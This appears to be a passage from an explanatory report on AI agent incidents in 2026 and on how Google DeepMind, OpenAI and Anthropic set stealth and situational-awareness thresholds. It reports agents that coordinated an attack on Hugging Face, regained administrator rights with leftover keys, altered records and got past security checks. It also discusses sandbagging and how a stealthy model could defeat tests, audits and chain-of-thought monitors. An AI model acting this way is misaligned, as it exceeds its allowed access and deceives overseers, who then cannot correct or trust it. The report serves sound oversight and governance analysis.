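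Luck also helped stop the attack. Early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The attack had therefore lost most of its force before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Shutting them out did not end the trouble at OpenAI, where on 19 July agents in a separate test regained administrator rights with key material that earlier agents had left behind. This is a partial exception to the premise that an attempt ends once it is noticed.

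AISI is similarly cautious about its own case, saying that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the reviewing model in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are plausible because the agents wrote their plans down openly. But OpenAI made these claims after studying the attack, and a monitor that recognises a known attack may miss a new one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, and the staff who received the June alert did not stop it.

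### The incidents that nobody found

The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how often agents escape notice. Suppose, for illustration, that agents caused ten conspicuous incidents and ten well-hidden ones, and that people discovered nine of the conspicuous ones and one of the hidden ones. A reader of the public record might conclude that agents nearly always act conspicuously, although half the incidents were well hidden.

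The recorded delays are too short for a similar reason. A list made in 2026 cannot include an incident from May 2026 that takes two years to discover, so incidents found quickly are overrepresented. As companies search their older records, the average delay will probably rise even if their monitoring improves.

Chance and publicity also affect what people find. Anthropic's three incidents might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Systematic logs would make the count depend less on which cases attract attention, but they would still not include incidents that nobody noticed.

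There is some reason to doubt that agents have already hidden something much more serious. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough falsification might leave no sign in a transcript, but they found only crude tests, and they argue that some intermediate attempts should have turned up if agents had progressed to perfect concealment. This argument is fairly persuasive for the period they studied, when the agents were sharing their techniques on a message board the investigators could read, but less so for a model that works alone or is already skilled at concealment from the start.

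Companies could estimate how many incidents they are missing by having two teams search the same records independently. If one team finds ten incidents, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the second team has found 40% of what the first found. If its eight incidents are also 40% of the total, there are about 20, six more than the 14 the teams found between them. The method works only if both teams have a fair chance of finding every incident. An agent that hid well would probably escape both, so the true number could be higher than the estimate.

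## How developers turn the scores into thresholds and deployment decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing how many incidents they have missed. They can use stealth scores as a premise in an argument that the model is safe, or set a threshold in advance and commit to certain steps if a model crosses it. Google DeepMind does both, while OpenAI and Anthropic treat stealth less distinctly in their rules.

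### The inability argument, premise by premise

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro has three premises and two conclusions.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. A model with both abilities would pass the stealth and situational awareness challenges.
3. The model fails most of them.
4. It therefore lacks at least one of the two abilities.
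5. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming, even if it is misaligned.

In this form the argument is valid, so the dispute is over the premises, and different evidence bears on each.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both abilities | Threat modelling, the record of human employees, real incidents, measurements of monitors | Ordinary checks miss a single disastrous change, or nobody is watching |
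| A model with both abilities would pass | Human scores on the same challenges, checks for sandbagging, the quality of elicitation | The model holds back, or the challenges test the wrong skills |
| The model fails | The scores | The deployed agent has better tools than the tested one |

Simulations of what models do without instruction aren't evidence for or against any of the three premises, because the argument already assumes that the model has the worst possible motives.

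The argument depends most on the first premise, which has the least evidence. Google DeepMind said it supported the claim about human employees with threat modelling and examples. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They call this an intuitive analogy. They also found that the sources cited for the need for situational awareness support the view that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a "basic" level is the right minimum.

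The premise is also hard to assess without knowing where the model will work. Google DeepMind applied its argument to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. Checks that would stop a saboteur in one research team might not exist everywhere in the company.

Barrett and colleagues describe how two models could together cause severe harm. A current model could weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Both models could pass if tested separately, because the first cannot do severe harm alone and the second is judged safe on the assumption that the safety systems still work.

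Because severe harm is thought to require both stealth and situational awareness, the safety argument still holds if a model acquires only one. Google DeepMind reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including "Max Tokens" and one about how often oversight takes place. The model was inconsistent on other challenges and no stealthier than Gemini 3 Pro, so the company judged it still below the level of concern. If later models continue to improve in situational awareness, the argument will depend on their lack of stealth alone. Even now, requiring both abilities adds little assurance, because sandbagging or weak planning could explain failures on both sets of challenges.

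The argument will also hold only for a limited time. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of the skills behind stealth and situational awareness make a model more useful, so its developer is working to introduce abilities that would defeat the argument. They want any such safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a release decision. If the case was only research, some of their criticism is less serious. That defence is weaker for Gemini 3 Pro, because the company used the same reasoning in its safety report to discount the deception that outside testers had found.

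### What the case rests on once a model passes

When a model passes the challenges, the third premise is false and the inability argument no longer applies. The developer can still argue that overseers would catch the model or that it would not try to do harm.

A safety case based on reading the chain of thought has three premises of its own. The model must be unable to do the harm without writing out its reasoning, a reader must be able to recognise the plan in that text, and an automated reader must be able to do so across all the model's work. The recent fall in monitorability most directly weakens the first two. In its 2025 rules, Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model able to plan effectively in ways nobody can monitor might need other safeguards, which researchers were still developing.

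Monitoring can take over from the inability argument if models still write out their plans when they become dangerously stealthy. If they stop needing to write out their plans before then, a developer could lose the inability argument with no adequate monitoring to replace it. By late 2026, monitorability had already fallen noticeably, while the highest published stealth count was still two challenges out of five, achieved by models from early 2025.

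The other option is to show that the model is very unlikely to attempt harm, using evidence from simulations, honeypots and audits of the model's goals. But a developer needs this argument only for models that have passed the tests of stealth and situational awareness, and these models are the best able to recognise an audit and behave well during it. Good behaviour is still some evidence, particularly if it continues over a long period of real use, but the developer should give it less weight than the same behaviour from a model that failed those tests.

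### Google DeepMind's rules before and after April 2026

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, included two such levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning reasoning about how to achieve a goal.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model would reach Level 1 if it understood its deployment and could get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It would reach Level 2 if the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its chain of thought. Google DeepMind called both levels illustrative and attached no criteria for accepting the risk, so the framework did not settle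 whether the company could release a model that reached Level 1. For Level 1, the company suggested automated monitoring of the chain of thought, which it said it "may" apply to high-stakes internal uses. For Level 2, it suggested future research.

Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, replaced the two levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Its definition repeats that of the old Level 1 almost word for word. Tracked levels are for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". In an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan explain that these levels should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner.

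The consequences of reaching the threshold are new. Google DeepMind must periodically assess the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards. The assessments must cover high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. They may consider the model's inclinations, its abilities and the company's defences, but need not. If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought.

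| | Version 3.0, instrumental reasoning Level 1 | Version 3.1, stealth tracked level | Version 3.1, critical levels for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Severe | Significant | Severe |
| Status | Illustrative | In force | In force |
| Alert threshold | Used in practice | None required | Required |
| Safety case | None specified | Not required | Required |
| Recommended security for the weights | None | None, but must be "adequate" | Level 3 or 4 on a scale based on RAND's |

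An alert threshold is set below the critical level so that a model does not cross the critical level between full assessments. If the critical level is a score of 60 and each new model scores at most 10 points more than the last, an alert threshold of 50 always gives at least one model's notice. It would give none if scores jumped as Claude's did in the replication experiments by Air and colleagues. Google DeepMind still uses early tests to judge how close a model is to the stealth level, but it does not commit to an alert threshold for that level.

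A company can still release a model that has reached the tracked level if it shows that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that such harm would require. The second option requires no particular safeguard against scheming, and it relies on the kind of evidence that a stealthy model can best distort.

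### Whether the change strengthened the rule

The new rule is stronger than version 3.0's because Google DeepMind must now act when a model reaches the level. The company has also committed to considering internal use, where sabotage of research would take place.

Google DeepMind kept the definition of Level 1 but moved it to a lower class of harm. The company had listed this ability among the routes to severe harm and now treats it as a route to significant harm, so a model that reaches Level 1 needs no safety case. The company aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, but it makes no similar commitment for tracked levels such as Level 1.

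The company did not directly replace Level 2, which described a model that could undermine control even while people read its reasoning. Such a model became a more realistic concern in the months after the company dropped the level. The company could still respond to one under the new rule, because its risk assessments must consider whether a model could get around the safeguards, but it no longer has a separate threshold for when monitoring is not enough.

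Version 3.1 of the framework bases the risk of severe harm from misalignment on how much a model can contribute to AI research. To reach one critical level, for example, a model must be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind had earlier described its tests of research ability as the more mature way to manage this risk, which is a reasonable ground for relying on them. But this approach conflicts with the inability argument. If a misaligned model lacks only the stealth of the best humans to cause severe harm, it could gain that stealth without being able to replace a research team, and the framework would not treat it as capable of severe harm because of its stealth.

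Strong protection for the weights makes it harder for a thief to steal them and for a model to copy itself out. But the stealth threshold also lacks a recommended level of security. The company may consider its protection adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, so developers could all meet that standard while protecting their weights badly.

The definition is hard to apply. A member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomes the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) but calls this one "notably vague" and arguably the most important to get right. The member adds that readers cannot tell which tests would decide whether a model had reached it. The definition also leaves open how certain the company has to be. If its staff think there is a 5% chance that a model could seriously undermine human control, some people would say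 they cannot rule it out, while others would say they have ruled it out for practical purposes.

Finally, the acceptance rules require little of a model still in development. The company must judge its security adequate, but only external releases and high-risk internal uses require it to show that the risk of significant harm is acceptable. A model could therefore reach the stealth level and continue training without anyone having to show that its safeguards or inclinations keep that risk low. Yet several of the incidents of 2026 began while models were being tested or trained.

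### Whether any Gemini model has reached the level

No Gemini model is known to have reached either the old level or the new one.

| Model | Rules applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Version 3.0 | Neither instrumental reasoning level reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Version 3.1 | No tracked or critical level reached |
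| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Version 3.1 | Relied on the assessment of 3.7 Flash |

The last two results come from Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company carried over the earlier result because it found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model. Version 3.1 allows this because it requires a full reassessment of a later model version only if the model's abilities have grown materially and the company believes that growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 had only the first condition.

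This gives Google DeepMind more discretion, but as a safeguard, the company compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, not simply with its immediate predecessor. Five updates that each raised a score by 4% would look minor one at a time, but together they would raise it by about 22%, which the company would have to consider.

Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so these results are weak evidence about its most capable systems. There is no known result for Gemini 4 Argon, the model for which the question matters most. Google has acknowledged that Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, so chain-of-thought monitoring would be a less dependable safeguard if Argon did reach the level.

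### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat stealth and autonomy

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards separately as "research categories", which OpenAI commits to studying but sets no thresholds for. A risk qualifies for a threshold only if it meets several conditions, including that OpenAI can measure it and that the harm would be immediate or irreversible.

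This is partly reasonable, because a threshold that nobody can measure gives only an appearance of control, and the stealth tests described earlier rest on few human participants and a handful of challenges. But a model could do very well on such tests without crossing a threshold that affects its release. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to alter records and got past security checks, so by July 2026 undermining safeguards was no longer only a research topic.

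In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, a period when Google DeepMind's acceptance rules require only adequate security. An inability argument would be difficult to make for a training run because the model's abilities keep changing, so test results from the first week may no longer hold in the sixth. The developer would have to test repeatedly or rely mainly on containment and monitoring.

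Anthropic treats stealth as one part of a wider judgement about how dangerous its models are. Its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, of February 2026, relies on Risk Reports that set out this overall case. In its 2025 pilot report, which shows the method, Anthropic argued separately that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks and that it lacked consistent dangerous goals, and described its monitoring as a further protection. It then examined specific routes to catastrophe, starting with widespread sandbagging on safety research.

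The pilot report also examines whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each claim. For the claim about goals, Anthropic considered how well the model could reason about being tested, whether its behaviour stayed consistent after deployment, and whether test material had leaked into its training data. It also drew on trials with "model organisms", models that researchers give a hidden flaw to see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report likewise keeps parallel lines of argument in case its test results are misleading.

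Parallel arguments help most when their errors are independent. If three such arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the model is skilled enough to defeat all three, by sandbagging on the ability tests, behaving well in the audit and evading the monitor, the chance that all three are wrong rises to about 2.1%. Anthropic's separate checks for deception are therefore the most valuable part of its method, because they address an error that would affect all its arguments.

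### A threshold of its own or one input among several

A threshold is useful because the developer sets it before knowing the result. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and whose competitors are about to release theirs, will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss a worrying score. If it has already committed to a response, outsiders can check whether it kept its word. A wider judgement offers less protection, because the company can give more weight to whichever argument still favours release.

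The argument for a wider judgement is that a model's stealth depends on the overseer, so a single capability threshold cannot separate safe deployments from unsafe ones. Barrett and colleagues go further, drawing on experience in aviation, medicine and nuclear power to argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. They say the developer must also show that its processes and organisation are sound. OpenAI's response to the June alert supports their argument, since no test of the model would have revealed that the on-call staff would let the run continue.

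A developer can combine a threshold with a wider judgement by using the threshold to determine when it must make the fuller case. Version 3.1 works roughly this way for a model that reaches the stealth level. For a model that does not, Google DeepMind accepts the risk on the ground that the model should lack the abilities that harm requires. This is harder to defend, because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A more cautious rule would keep the extra duties for models that reach the level, but would require more than a low score before accepting the risk from other models, at least the most capable ones.

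This would take extra work, which would probably reveal little about small or older models. The developer could limit it to models that do high-risk internal work, where sabotage would matter most and the company already has most of the evidence.

Outside review could reduce convenient judgements under either approach. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic has promised to seek external review of them under certain conditions. Google DeepMind commits only to involving outsiders as needed and does not specify who can block a release. The review by Barrett and colleagues took about four person-months, with limited contact with the company. That is little work compared with developing a leading model, but a long delay if the review starts only when the model is ready for release.

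Reviewers could check more if developers stated in advance what would change their minds. Google DeepMind could publish which challenges a model would have to pass, and at what rate, to reach the tracked level. Anthropic could name the results that would make it abandon one of its arguments.
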